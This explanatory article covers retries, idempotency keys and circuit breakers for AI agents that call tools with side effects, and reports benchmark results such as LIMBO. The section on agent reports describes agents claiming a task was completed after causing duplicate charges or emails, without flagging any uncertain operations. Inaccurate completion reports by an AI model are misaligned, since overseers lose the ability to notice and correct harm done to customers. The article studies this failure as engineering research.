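# Idempotency, retry limits and runaway repetition in autonomous AI agents

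## What do idempotency, exactly-once, retry limits and circuit breakers mean for an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a call to an outside tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Many tools have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, such as charging a card, sending an email or starting a rented server. Repeating a call with side effects can do harm, such as charging a customer twice, whereas repeating a web search only wastes a little time.

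An agent may repeat an action because a network reply went missing, because the model returned to a step it had already taken, or because nothing in the surrounding software ended the run. Engineers of distributed systems (programs on separate machines that cooperate by exchanging messages) have dealt with missing replies for decades, and guidance for agent builders now refers to their safeguards by name: idempotency, exactly-once processing, bounded retries and circuit breakers. The engineers built these safeguards for programs that repeat a request only where a programmer wrote a retry. An agent can also repeat a request because the model chose to, and it isn't obvious how well the safeguards work in that case.

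Suppose a company's agent collects overdue invoices and asks a billing service to charge a customer's card $120. The harness, the ordinary software around the model that sends its tool calls and handles errors, gets no reply for thirty seconds and reports to the model that the request timed out. The timeout doesn't show whether the charge went through, so if the model charges the card again, the customer may pay $240, and if it moves on, the company may never get its money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a longer task, where an agent creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer. Running the whole task again can duplicate irreversible effects, and stopping can leave legitimate work undone.

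### Where a repeat can begin

In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task and the history of the run so far. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a customer number and an amount. The harness turns this text into a network request, usually through a library from the billing company. The service acts on the request and replies, the harness adds the reply to the history, and the next turn starts. The model handles only text, so its only information about the network is what the harness writes into the history.

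A repeat can start at five places along this path, and the billing service receives something different in each case.

| Where it begins | What sets it off | What reaches the billing service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network library | No reply, or a temporary error | The same request, with the same identifier if the library attached one |
| Harness | Its own retry rule for failed tool calls | The same arguments, with a new identifier unless the harness saved the old one |
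| Model | An error message in the history, or a lost memory of having acted | A newly written request, perhaps in different words |
| Restarted process | A crash in the middle of a run | Any step that the program had not yet recorded as finished |
| Second agent | A coordinator reassigns the task, or two agents pick up one invoice | A request from another client, with no link to the earlier one |

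The layers often have no record of each other's retries. The payments company Stripe supplies libraries that can resend failed requests automatically, so with the library set to two retries, a single "timed out" in the model's history may represent three attempts. The library protects against duplicates only within that one call. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that an application that retries across separate library calls, or across a restart, has to save its own identifier and supply it with every attempt.

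Restarting a program can also repeat work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that resumes interrupted programs and, by default, reruns any step that was under way when the program crashed. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* says this is safe only for operations that tolerate repetition. When one agent passes work to another, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises having the coordinating program send an identifier with the subtask.

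### Why the sender cannot tell a lost request from a lost reply

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three points at which a client's call can fail. The connection can fail before the request arrives, the call can fail while the server is partway through the work, or the server can finish but the connection can break before the response reaches the client. Sometimes the client can rule out the last two, for example when it never managed to connect. But once it has sent the request, it can learn the outcome only over the same network. If it requests a charge and gets no response, it can't tell whether the request was lost or the charge went through and the receipt was lost. The service could ask the client to confirm that the response had arrived, but that confirmation could also be lost.

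Even with a longer wait, a timeout doesn't show that a request failed. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the time limit at the matching percentile of the service's normal response time, in this case the 99.9th. At that rate, a company that makes 100,000 charges a day would get about 100 timeouts a day from requests that were merely slow, and most of those cards would still be charged.

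An error message can leave the outcome as ambiguous as no reply would, because it doesn't always show whether the requested action took place. Stripe tells its customers to treat a reply with status code 500 (a general server error) as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects before it failed. Zhu and colleagues describe a batch update that changes some records and then returns an error. A model that assumes an error means nothing happened will sometimes be wrong, and it can't tell when from the text it receives.

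### At most once, at least once, and the trouble with exactly once

Since the sender can't find out, it has to choose a policy, and two are easy to implement. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* defines both. Under at-most-once delivery, the client sends a request once and never repeats it. Under at-least-once delivery, it repeats the request until it gets a confirmation. An invoice agent using at-most-once delivery will fail to collect some payments, and one using at-least-once delivery will collect some twice.

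A worker that takes jobs from a message queue faces the same choice. It acknowledges each message so that the queue can drop it. If it does the job first and crashes before acknowledging, the queue sends the message again. This is at-least-once delivery (Brave New Geek, *You Cannot Have Exactly-Once Delivery*, 2015). If it acknowledges first and crashes before finishing the job, the job is lost.

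That title is a common slogan among engineers, but Garret (2024) objects that a receiver can keep a list of every message it has received and discard repeats, so at-least-once delivery plus a filter gives exactly-once delivery. Garret doesn't recommend building it that way but holds that it refutes the slogan. Lampson (2020), in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, likewise counts a queue with permanently stored messages and identifiers as exactly once. Both sides agree that copies of a message may cross the network several times. Much of the disagreement is over whether "delivery" means each crossing or the moment when the filter hands the message to the program behind it.

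A customer's card can be charged twice even if the queue delivers the message exactly once. Suppose a worker receives the message, charges the card, and crashes before recording the charge. After restarting, it finds an unfinished job and charges the card again. Brooker (2014), in *Exactly-Once Delivery May Not Be What You Want*, concludes that system builders actually want exactly-once processing, in which each message has its side effect once, however many times the request is sent. Brooker knows of no neat general solution for all side effects and suspects that none exists. When the change and the record of it are in the same database, one transaction can write both or neither. A transaction can't do this for an email or a charge at another company.

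Brooker gives the example of a pizzeria whose workers sometimes walk off in the middle of an order. The owner then reassigns the order, so two pizzas may reach the same house. To prevent this, the owner numbers each order, and the driver asks at the door whether the household has already had a pizza with that number. If it has, the driver takes the duplicate away. Baking and driving still happen at least once per order, and the kitchen still wastes some dough, but each household ends up with one pizza. The check works because it happens where the pizza changes hands, and a clerk at the pizzeria could not have done it.

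### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network can do part of the job, which may make things faster, but the applications must still make sure the whole job is done correctly.

One of their cases comes from M.I.T., where a network checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checks didn't cover data while a gateway copied it inside its own memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. Over time, this corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printouts.

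A network can recognise and drop duplicate messages that it creates itself, but if an application gives up waiting and sends its request again, the network treats the second request as a different message. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a user who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a new login. Only the application can identify both attempts as the same request. They also note that the early ARPANET confirmed every message it delivered, but these confirmations were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the other machine had acted on the message. Only the application that performs the action can confirm that. An agent tool that returns "request accepted" likewise confirms that the request arrived, but not that the action was carried out.

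"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also warns that one must take care in identifying the ends, which is harder with an agent than it was in 1984. A careful harness can recognise its own resends, as a network can recognise its own copies. But when the model reads "timed out" and writes the charge a second time, the harness receives what looks like a new instruction, just as a network does when an application resends a message. The information that both calls concern one debt is in the task and the model's reasoning about it, one level above the software that usually checks for duplicates.

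### Idempotence

The word comes from mathematics, where a function is idempotent if applying it to its own result changes nothing further:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, because doing it twice leaves the ticket in the same state as doing it once. Adding the comment "We have issued your refund." is not, because doing it twice leaves two comments. Lampson gives a similar example in code, where setting x to a constant is harmless to repeat but setting x to x + 1 changes x each time. *Idempotent Receiver*, an entry in the messaging software design catalogue Enterprise Integration Patterns, applies the definition to messages, so a message that arrives several times should have the same effect as one that arrives once.

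Real systems need a slightly looser definition, because almost every request leaves some trace. In Helland's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (2017), processing a message is idempotent if processing it again makes no substantive change, and what counts as substantive depends on the application. An extra log line is not a substantive change, but an extra refund notice is, at least to the customer who reads it.

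The formula covers only repeats with nothing in between. If an agent closes a ticket, the customer reopens it, and a delayed copy of the first request then arrives, the ticket closes again and the customer's complaint disappears from the queue. "Set status to closed" is idempotent, but that doesn't make it safe to repeat after the ticket has been reopened.

Operations like g, or like charging a card, need an extra mechanism. Lampson recommends giving each action a unique identifier, storing the identifiers of completed actions, and discarding any request whose identifier is already stored. Helland and Campbell (2009), in *Building on Quicksand*, call the identifier a "uniquifier" and note that banks have used one since before computers. A paper check carries a bank number, an account number and a check number, which together let any bank recognise a check it has already paid.

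### An idempotency key at work

In web services, this identifier is called an idempotency key. The sender attaches it to a request so that the receiving service performs the request at most once. Stripe documents its version in detail, so the $120 charge can serve as an example.

Before the first attempt, the harness generates a long random string as the idempotency key and sends it in a header of the request, which also contains the customer number and the amount. Stripe charges the card and stores the status code and body of its reply under the key. The connection breaks before the reply arrives, so the harness times out and sends the request again with the same key and parameters. Stripe finds the key, does not charge the card again, and returns the stored reply with an extra header that marks it as a replay. If the first request had been lost before reaching Stripe, the key would have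 been new on the second attempt, and Stripe would have charged the card then. The harness resends the same request in both cases, so it doesn't need to determine whether the first one arrived.

Returning the old reply to a duplicate request matters as much as not repeating the work. As Helland remarks, the receiver can't detect whether its first reply arrived. If that reply was lost, a service that dropped the duplicate without responding would leave the sender still without an answer.

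The remaining rules, from Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and its error-handling guide, decide what happens when a retry is less tidy:

- If the first request is still running, Stripe answers with a conflict error (status code 409). The client should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key can start a second charge.
- If the key is the same but the parameters differ, Stripe returns an error and does not execute the new request. Before sending a corrected request under a new key, the client has to establish that the original neither succeeded nor is still in progress.
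- If the request fails validation, for instance because a required parameter is missing, Stripe stores nothing, and the client can fix the request and resend it.
- If execution began and ended in a 500 error, Stripe stores that error too. Every retry with the same key gets it back while Stripe keeps the key.
- Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. After deletion, the old key counts as new and the charge can run again.

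Under the last rule, a client that still has no answer after 24 hours should retrieve the relevant object from Stripe and examine the request's record to find out what happened, rather than use the old key or a new one. A read-back is a query like this, which checks after a failure whether the action took effect. An agent that pauses overnight for a manager's approval and resumes the next afternoon could well miss the 24-hour deadline.

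These rules are specific to Stripe, and they differ even among its own services. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes newer services that have a 30-day window and run the work again when a failed request is retried, whereas the older services replay the original error. An agent developer therefore can't tell exactly what a retry will do just from knowing that an API supports idempotency keys.

Two of the rules are awkward for language models. A model that rewrites a request seldom reproduces it word for word, so a retry may carry a slightly different description and trigger the error for changed parameters. A stored 500 error also comes back unchanged on every attempt, which looks to the agent like a key that doesn't work. In both cases the obvious next step is to generate a new key, which permits a second charge. AWS considers key generation the step most teams get wrong, since a key created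 at the time of the retry defeats the mechanism. Deriving a stable key when a model writes the request is a separate problem. Stripe also treats requests with different keys as separate operations, even if they settle the same invoice.

### Bounded retries, backoff and jitter

An idempotency key makes a repeated request harmless to the customer, but the service still has to receive and answer every copy. The Amazon article calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Retrying is worthwhile when failures are rare and random. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability p^N, so three attempts at a 10% failure rate reduce the chance of total failure to one in a thousand. But failures aren't independent when the service is overloaded. All N attempts fail together,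 and the extra traffic prolongs the overload.

Hence the usual combination of a limit on the number of retries and growing waits between them. Under exponential backoff the wait doubles after each failure, up to a cap. Jitter adds randomness, because a thousand clients that failed at the same instant would otherwise all come back at the same instant. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, made the case for it in *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015), and most of AWS's client libraries now support it. In the variant called full jitter, which Elasticdog's engineering notes write out, the wait before retry number n (counting from zero) is

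wait = random number between 0 and min(cap, base × 2^n)

With a base of one second and a cap of 20 seconds, the upper limits on successive waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 20, 20 seconds and so on. A client that gives up after five retries waits at most 31 seconds in total, and 15.5 on average.

Amazon's engineers also limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token from a limited supply, and once the supply runs out, the client can retry only at a fixed, slow rate. This limits total retries across many calls, whereas a retry count limits each call separately.

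The network library or the harness applies all of these rules, and they govern only resends of a single request. When the library gives up and the harness reports the failure, the model can make the same call again on its next turn. The new call starts at n = 0 with a full allowance of retries, so the limits at each layer can multiply to give the total number of attempts.

### Circuit breakers

A retry limit applies to one call, so it doesn't stop an agent from making a new call after the last fifty have failed. A circuit breaker tracks failures across calls. It stops calls to a service after repeated failures and later lets a trial call through. The pattern, which Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007), is modelled on the electrical device and has three states.

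While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. It opens when failures cross a threshold, such as five in a row or half of all calls in a minute. An open breaker sends nothing to the service and returns an error at once, which reduces load on the service and saves the caller from waiting for timeouts. After a set period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets through one or a few trial calls. It closes if they succeed and opens for another period if they fail.

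The Amazon Builders' Library article warns that circuit breakers give a system distinct modes of behaviour, which are hard to test, and can considerably lengthen recovery time. It favours the token bucket, which slows retries without cutting off all traffic.

When an agent's circuit breaker is half-open, the trial call is a real call. If that call is the $120 charge, it needs an idempotency key like any other attempt. A harmless read would make a better trial. An open breaker also returns an error, which an ordinary program handles with a fixed branch, but a model receives it as text and may look for a different tool that does the same job. That tool is perhaps a second payment provider whose own breaker is closed and which has no record of the first charge, whose outcome is still unknown.

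### Transport-level and semantic failures

Everything so far concerns transport-level failure, in which the network loses, delays or duplicates a request or reply between the agent and a service. The $120 charge with the missing receipt is an example. The agent was right to request the payment, and the only doubt is whether it went through. Retrying with the same idempotency key resolves that doubt, provided the service honours the key and the retry falls within the key's time window.

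In a semantic failure, the service correctly executes a request that the agent should not have made, or should not have repeated. Suppose the charge succeeds on the first attempt and the receipt arrives. Sixty turns later, the harness has shortened the history to fit the model's context window, which removed the record of the payment. The model finds the invoice still marked overdue, because nobody has updated the accounts, and charges the card again. This request has a new idempotency key, so Stripe treats it as a separate charge and performs it exactly once. Because no call failed, neither the retry limit nor the circuit breaker is triggered.

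Saltzer and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a bank. The bank's auditing procedures catch withdrawals from the wrong account as well as coordination errors in the underlying database. But a database that works perfectly will still carry out a withdrawal from the wrong account. To detect the invoice agent's second charge, some component would need the information that the customer owed $120 only once, which neither request contains.

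## After a timeout, what prevents an agent from doing the same thing twice?

When the $120 charge times out, the agent can look up the customer's charges before trying again, the harness can retry or hold back for it, and the billing service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how much each of these contributes. Li calls the service's part the "tool contract", which covers whether the service accepts idempotency keys, whether clients can look up past actions, and how soon a new action appears in the lookup. When a lookup can reveal what happened to the first request, strong models hardly ever repeat the action. When it can't, the same models repeat the action more than half the time, and whether they do depends mostly on the tool contract.

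### How the LIMBO benchmark works

An agent that retries after every timeout will look competent whenever the first request was lost. Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), a Research Square preprint, addresses this with pairs of simulated worlds. The agent receives the same timeout in both, but the action happened in only one, so neither always retrying nor never retrying works in both. According to Li, Sun tested five models on 81 software engineering templates, and they retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. Sun left out lookups that lag behind events and requests that only partly complete.

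Li reused the paired worlds in a benchmark called LIMBO, which adds requests that arrive late or twice. Its six simulated services cover billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, a database and software deployment. A typical task is to bill three customers for an invoice and notify the finance team. The longest task takes about ten actions across five services.

The services follow the conventions of real ones. The billing service honours idempotency keys, as Stripe does, and so does one social platform. The other nine kinds of non-idempotent write accept no key. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one social platform has no way to list posts. The agent can also wait in simulated time or ask an on-call operator, who answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes.

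In each test run, or episode, LIMBO attaches at most one fault, of twelve possible kinds, to one chosen action. Four kinds combine a timeout or a 500 error with a request that the service either did or did not execute. Two delay the request, one by 90 seconds and the other by a random and possibly much longer time. One interrupts a batch halfway, and one delivers a request twice. The other four return a plain refusal, such as a rate limit, which shows that the service did not execute the request.

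LIMBO grades each episode from the final state of the services and a ledger of every effect that actually occurred. An episode counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect happened and none happened twice. If the agent charges a card twice and later refunds one charge, the second charge still counts as a duplicate.

Li ran nine models from five companies in a minimal harness, and also ran several of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI). Li varied the prompts, retry rules and tool contracts, for a total of 25,930 episodes. Every model faced the same tasks and faults, so Li could compare them episode by episode.

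### Lost replies, late commits and redeliveries

Li classifies six of the models as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models in the table are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash. The pooled figures exclude GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

| What happens to the request | What the agent receives | Episodes with a duplicate, frontier models | Weaker models |
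| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service executes it and the reply gets lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service executes it but reports a failure | 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| The service executes it 90 seconds after the agent sent it (late commit) | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers it twice (redelivery) | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models rarely duplicate an action after a lost reply because they nearly always check first whether it went through. If they find the charge or the post, they move on. When the service had never executed the request, agents still completed the task in 99% of episodes and caused a duplicate in only 0.6%, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by giving up whenever they were unsure. They also had no hidden clue about whether the request had executed. Their first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of paired worlds, and two runs of the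 same world agreed no more often than that.

A 500 error misled models more often than a timeout did. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error and immediately sent the same email again. The recipients got two copies, and the model reported the task as completed.

A late commit happens when a request takes effect after the agent has given up on it. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered this while announcing a software release on LinkedIn. Its post timed out, so it listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. It listed the posts once more, finished the remaining steps and reported success. At 90 seconds, the first post also went live.

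GPT-6 Astra caused a duplicate in 25% of late commits, compared with 72% for Grok 4.7. In the same LinkedIn task, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for help instead of posting again. In 99% of the 84 late-commit episodes where an agent never resent the request, the action took effect exactly once.

The way agents waited did not prevent duplicates. Li counted 123 late-commit episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all ended in a duplicate. In nearly all of them, the service's lookups lagged, and the agent waited for the documented lag, starting when it received the error. Suppose an email leaves 90 seconds after the agent requested it and takes two more minutes to appear in the Sent folder, at 210 seconds. An agent that gets its timeout at 30 seconds and then waits two minutes will check at 150 seconds, find nothing and send the email again.

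When a message is redelivered, an agent has no reason to check, since the reply reports success. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a similar event in a live system. On 1 May 2026, an outside service sent a message that started an agent's run, but a proxy between them wrongly returned an error. Eight seconds later, the service sent the same message again. The developers released a fix that day that stores each request for 30 seconds and answers an identical copy with the original response.

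The 74% figure for redelivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's actions are writes that accept no key and aren't idempotent. Such a write will happen twice whatever the agent does afterwards, which is why all eight models in the pooled results scored 74% or 75%. A set of services with more keys would have produced a lower figure.

### How much the model, the harness and the contract each explain

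Li fitted a statistical model that predicts which episodes contain a duplicate, then used a Shapley decomposition to divide its explanatory power among the factors. This method adds the factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. For faults that an immediate read-back can resolve (lost replies, misleading 500 errors and half-finished batches), the choice of AI model accounts for 53% of the explained variance, the tool contract for 30% and the type of fault for 18%. For late commits and redeliveries, the contract accounts for 81%, the type of fault for 10% and the AI model for 8%.

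In a separate experiment comparing harnesses, the harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance on resolvable faults and 0% on the others. The model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because that experiment used only frontier models, which are all good at reading back.

These percentages depend on what Li chose to vary, and would shift in a test with more similar contracts or more dissimilar models. The model's very low share comes partly from including redelivery, where no model can do anything after the event. Li also did not preregister the split into two classes. The preregistered analysis pooled all the faults and attributed 56% to the type of fault, 36% to the contract and 9% to the model, which hides that the model matters a lot for some faults and hardly at all for others.

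### Why no amount of checking is enough

Li proves that any agent relying on checks alone, however patient, can make a duplicate like the one on LinkedIn. Suppose the $120 charge goes to a billing service that doesn't accept idempotency keys. The table shows a careful agent in two scenarios, with time measured from the timeout.

| Time | If the network lost the first request | If the first request is only delayed |
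| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The agent receives a timeout | The agent receives a timeout |
| 10 s | The read-back finds no charge | The read-back finds no charge |
| 15 s | The agent sends a new request, and the service charges $120 | The agent sends a new request, and the service charges $120 |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The first request lands, and the service charges another $120 |

Sending the new request is right in only one of the two cases, but at 15 seconds the agent has the same information in both, so it can't tell which one it is in.

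The general proof has the same structure. Take any policy that bases its actions only on what the agent observes, and suppose it always gets the card charged within T seconds when the first request was lost. In that world no other request is on its way, so the policy must send a new one at some time before T. Now consider a world in which the first request isn't lost but lands after a delay δ, with

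δ > T + λ

where λ is the lag before a new charge appears in the lookup. Until the policy sends its new request, every reply and every read-back is the same as in the first world, so the policy sends the request here too. The first request then lands as well, and the customer pays twice. Choosing at random when to resend doesn't help, because the odds are the same in both worlds. A more patient policy has a larger T, but a longer delay still defeats it.

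The proof assumes that the policy always finishes the job when the first request was lost. An agent without this requirement can avoid all duplicates by using at-most-once delivery. Instead of retrying after a timeout, it tells the user that the charge may or may not have gone through.

The proof also assumes that there is no known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the agent sent it, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds and then check. If the check finds nothing, the agent can safely send a new request. Li notes that few real services document such a limit, and none of LIMBO's do.

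Asking a person has the same problem unless that person can see requests still in transit or takes long enough to reply that they have arrived. LIMBO's operator takes 15 minutes to reply, and by then a request delayed by 90 seconds has already arrived.

### Why a reused key is enough

An idempotency key prevents a double charge even when the original request arrives after the retry. Suppose both requests in the table carry the same key. The service charges $120 for the retry at 15 seconds. When the delayed original arrives at 90 seconds, the service treats it as a repeat and does not charge the card again.

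Li's second proof generalises this. Suppose a service executes at most one request per key and returns the original result for any repeat. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the delayed original and any copy the network makes, so at most one copy takes effect. If the agent keeps resending until it gets a confirmation, at least one copy takes effect, so the request takes effect exactly once. For a batch, a repeat must also resume where the interrupted attempt stopped.

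The agent has to attach an idempotency key to the first request, because a key added only to the retry can't stop the original from also being carried out. The service also has to keep the key for longer than the longest delay.

The instruction to keep resending matters too, because the sender can't learn from a key alone whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. One version used stable keys, a durable log of actions and a check of the target service after each crash. It never repeated an effect across 200 crashes and replays, while three simpler versions each did so 117 times. When Xu removed only the check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the effect, the software could not establish whether the action had happened. It was built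 to report such actions as ambiguous rather than resend them, which protected the customer but left the task stuck.

### What waiting costs

A known limit on how late a request can take effect would make checking safe, so a harness could assume one. Li tested harness rules that do this. When the model repeats a request whose outcome is unknown, the harness holds the repeat until the assumed limit has passed since the original request, plus the documented lag of the lookup. It then looks for the original's effect and lets the repeat through only if the effect is missing.

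In one set of episodes, every late request landed after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, with a delay of one to two minutes about as likely as one of two to four minutes, and so on for each doubling. Most delays therefore lasted minutes, but some were very long. The table gives exactly-once success and the average episode length in simulated minutes across four models.

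| Rule | 90-second delay | Variable delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule, the model decides | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Assume a limit of 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Assume a limit of 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Assume a limit of 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Assume a limit of 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| No rule, but every write accepts a key | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

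Waiting works very well when delays are short and predictable. A two-minute limit adds about one minute per episode and works better than idempotency keys, since agents don't always use keys correctly. When delays vary, 16% of episodes still have a duplicate even with an hour of waiting. Even a harness that knew how long each request needed, and waited exactly that long, averaged 19.5 minutes per episode.

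The exact success rates depend on the delays Li chose to simulate. No delay in LIMBO exceeds two hours, so a rule that waited slightly longer would have outlasted them all, but few users would accept the wait. Real services may have shorter delays, or occasional ones that last for days after an outage, so somebody would have to measure them before setting a limit.

### Offering a key on every write

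Li next changed the contract so that every non-idempotent write accepted an idempotency key, and added one sentence to each tool's description to explain the key. Nobody told the agents to use the keys, but they attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Duplicates after late commits fell from 61% to 9%, and after redeliveries from 74% to 7%.

The remaining duplicates came from agents using idempotency keys incorrectly. Agents reused the original key in 432 resends of late requests, and none of these led to a duplicate. In another 56 resends, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries led to duplicates. Li suggests that the harness should set one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies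 on a retry.

Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) had already indicated that keys prevent duplicates only when they stay the same across retries. Like LIMBO, it counts duplicates using a hidden record of real effects, but its reported results come from scripted agents, fixed programs that stand in for a model. These results show how a given retry rule affects a service, but not whether a model will check the service's state before retrying, attach a key without being asked, or consult an operator. Those choices account for much of the variation in LIMBO. Swamy concludes that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the calls, not on prompting. Li's results support this for late commits and redeliveries, but not for lost replies, where a better model or a clearer instruction prevents many duplicates.

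*UndoBench* (2026) is consistent with Li's experiment. In its experiment, when the server removed duplicates in every workflow, agents recovered from 97% of faults instead of 33% and never duplicated an effect.

### Retries and guards in the harness

The three production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, close to the 26% for the minimal harness running the same models. The rates were similar even though Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens per episode and the minimal harness about 12,000. When Li ran one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all four harnesses with idempotency keys available everywhere, none produced a duplicate.

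But a harness can do a lot of harm if it resends writes on its own. Li added a layer that retries timeouts and server errors up to three times with exponential backoff, as many client libraries do by default, and exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. When a reply gets lost, the layer repeats the action before the model receives any result, so the model's habit of checking first can't prevent the duplicate. With the layer in place, the strongest and weakest of the four models tested were within three percentage points of each other. The production harnesses evidently did not resend timed-out writes like this, since they produced very few duplicates after lost replies.

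A narrower rule, which retries only after rate-limit and "service unavailable" errors, left the results unchanged, because in LIMBO both errors mean that the service has not executed the request. Automatic retries are also safe when the library attaches a stable key, as Stripe's can. The damage comes from automatically retrying writes that accept no key.

Li also built a guard of fewer than 200 lines that uses only the tool contract. It builds on a wrapper from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) that checks before each retry. The guard also attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again after the documented lag, blocks repeats that nobody can verify, and adds a note telling the model that the outcome is unknown. It raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash from 59% to 76%. It changed nothing for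 Claude Opus 5.5, because that model already did most of the same things.

GPT-6 Sol did worse with the guard, as its duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%. The guard included a note that the harness would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, the model asked the operator for help in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's check was no better than the model's own at finding a request still in transit. Li attributes the increase in duplicates to the promise of verification, which fits the change in behaviour. But Li tried removing the note only for the two models that the guard helped most, so the explanation is plausible but untested for GPT-6 Sol.

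Frontier models created duplicates more often with a lookup that lagged behind recent writes than with no lookup. Among episodes in which the service had executed at least part of the request, 31% had duplicates with a lagging lookup and 13% with none. Agents without a way to check usually asked the operator, while agents with a lookup used it and trusted the result. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, agents that checked before resending caused duplicates in 13.4% of episodes with a lagging lookup and 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

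Li concludes from this that a lookup is worse than none if it misses recent or pending actions. That holds in LIMBO, where an operator is always available and always right, and where only one platform has no lookup. Removing the lookup would probably not reduce duplicates at a company whose on-call engineer is asleep or can see no more of the billing service than the agent can.

To find the best any harness could do without help from the services, Li gave one version access to the hidden record, including requests still in transit. That version reached 87% exactly-once success, and almost all of its remaining duplicates were redeliveries on writes that accept no key. The ordinary guard, which lacks this access, reached 99% with keys on every write.

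### What agents report afterwards

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. In 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operations it was unsure about. A manager reading such a report would have had no reason to check whether a customer had been billed twice.

Many of these reports were honest mistakes. After a redelivery, the agent had received confirmation of only one request, and after a late commit, it may have finished before the second effect appeared. But an agent that resends after a timeout has reason to say so, and the report form had a field for that. Agents also showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. They resent emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of ambiguous cases and repeated reversible actions without checking in 6.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

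### How far the results carry over

Every task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once, which most real instructions leave out. Li removed the sentence and reran part of the experiment with six models. On faults that an agent can resolve by reading back the state, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Weaker models accounted for most of that increase, rising from 29% to 51%, while frontier models stayed low, rising from 4% to 7%. Duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71%, and those after redelivery hardly changed.

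Documentation also mattered. When Li deleted the statements about lag from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on matched episodes. Adding five sentences of retry advice to the prompt raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 67% but had no effect on GPT-6 Sol's.

All of these rates apply to episodes in which LIMBO had caused a fault, so they don't show how often an agent in ordinary use will charge a customer twice. That depends on how often real requests arrive late or twice, which LIMBO doesn't measure. The services are simulations, the models ran with their providers' default settings, the harnesses could use only LIMBO's tools, and the tasks are short. Episodes without a fault produced no duplicates, so the benchmark contains no example of a semantic failure, such as an agent repeating a payment that has dropped out of its history. The good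 results for keys don't extend to such cases.

Weaker agents can also make the opposite mistake and leave an action undone. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) gave 15 open-weight models twelve tasks that required changing a system, and returned an ambiguous status for the change. The agents completed 70 of 180 episodes when there was no ambiguity, 67 when the status was ambiguous but the change had happened, and 14 when the status was ambiguous and the change had not happened. In 235 of the 310 episodes where agents received the ambiguous reply, they neither successfully checked nor successfully retried the change. The comparison with LIMBO is loose, because these models struggled with the tasks in general, and three of them completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even under normal conditions. Still, an agent that treats an ambiguous reply as success will rarely charge anyone twice,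 so it would score well on a test that counted only duplicates.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score whether the agent had grounds to retry separately from what the retry did.

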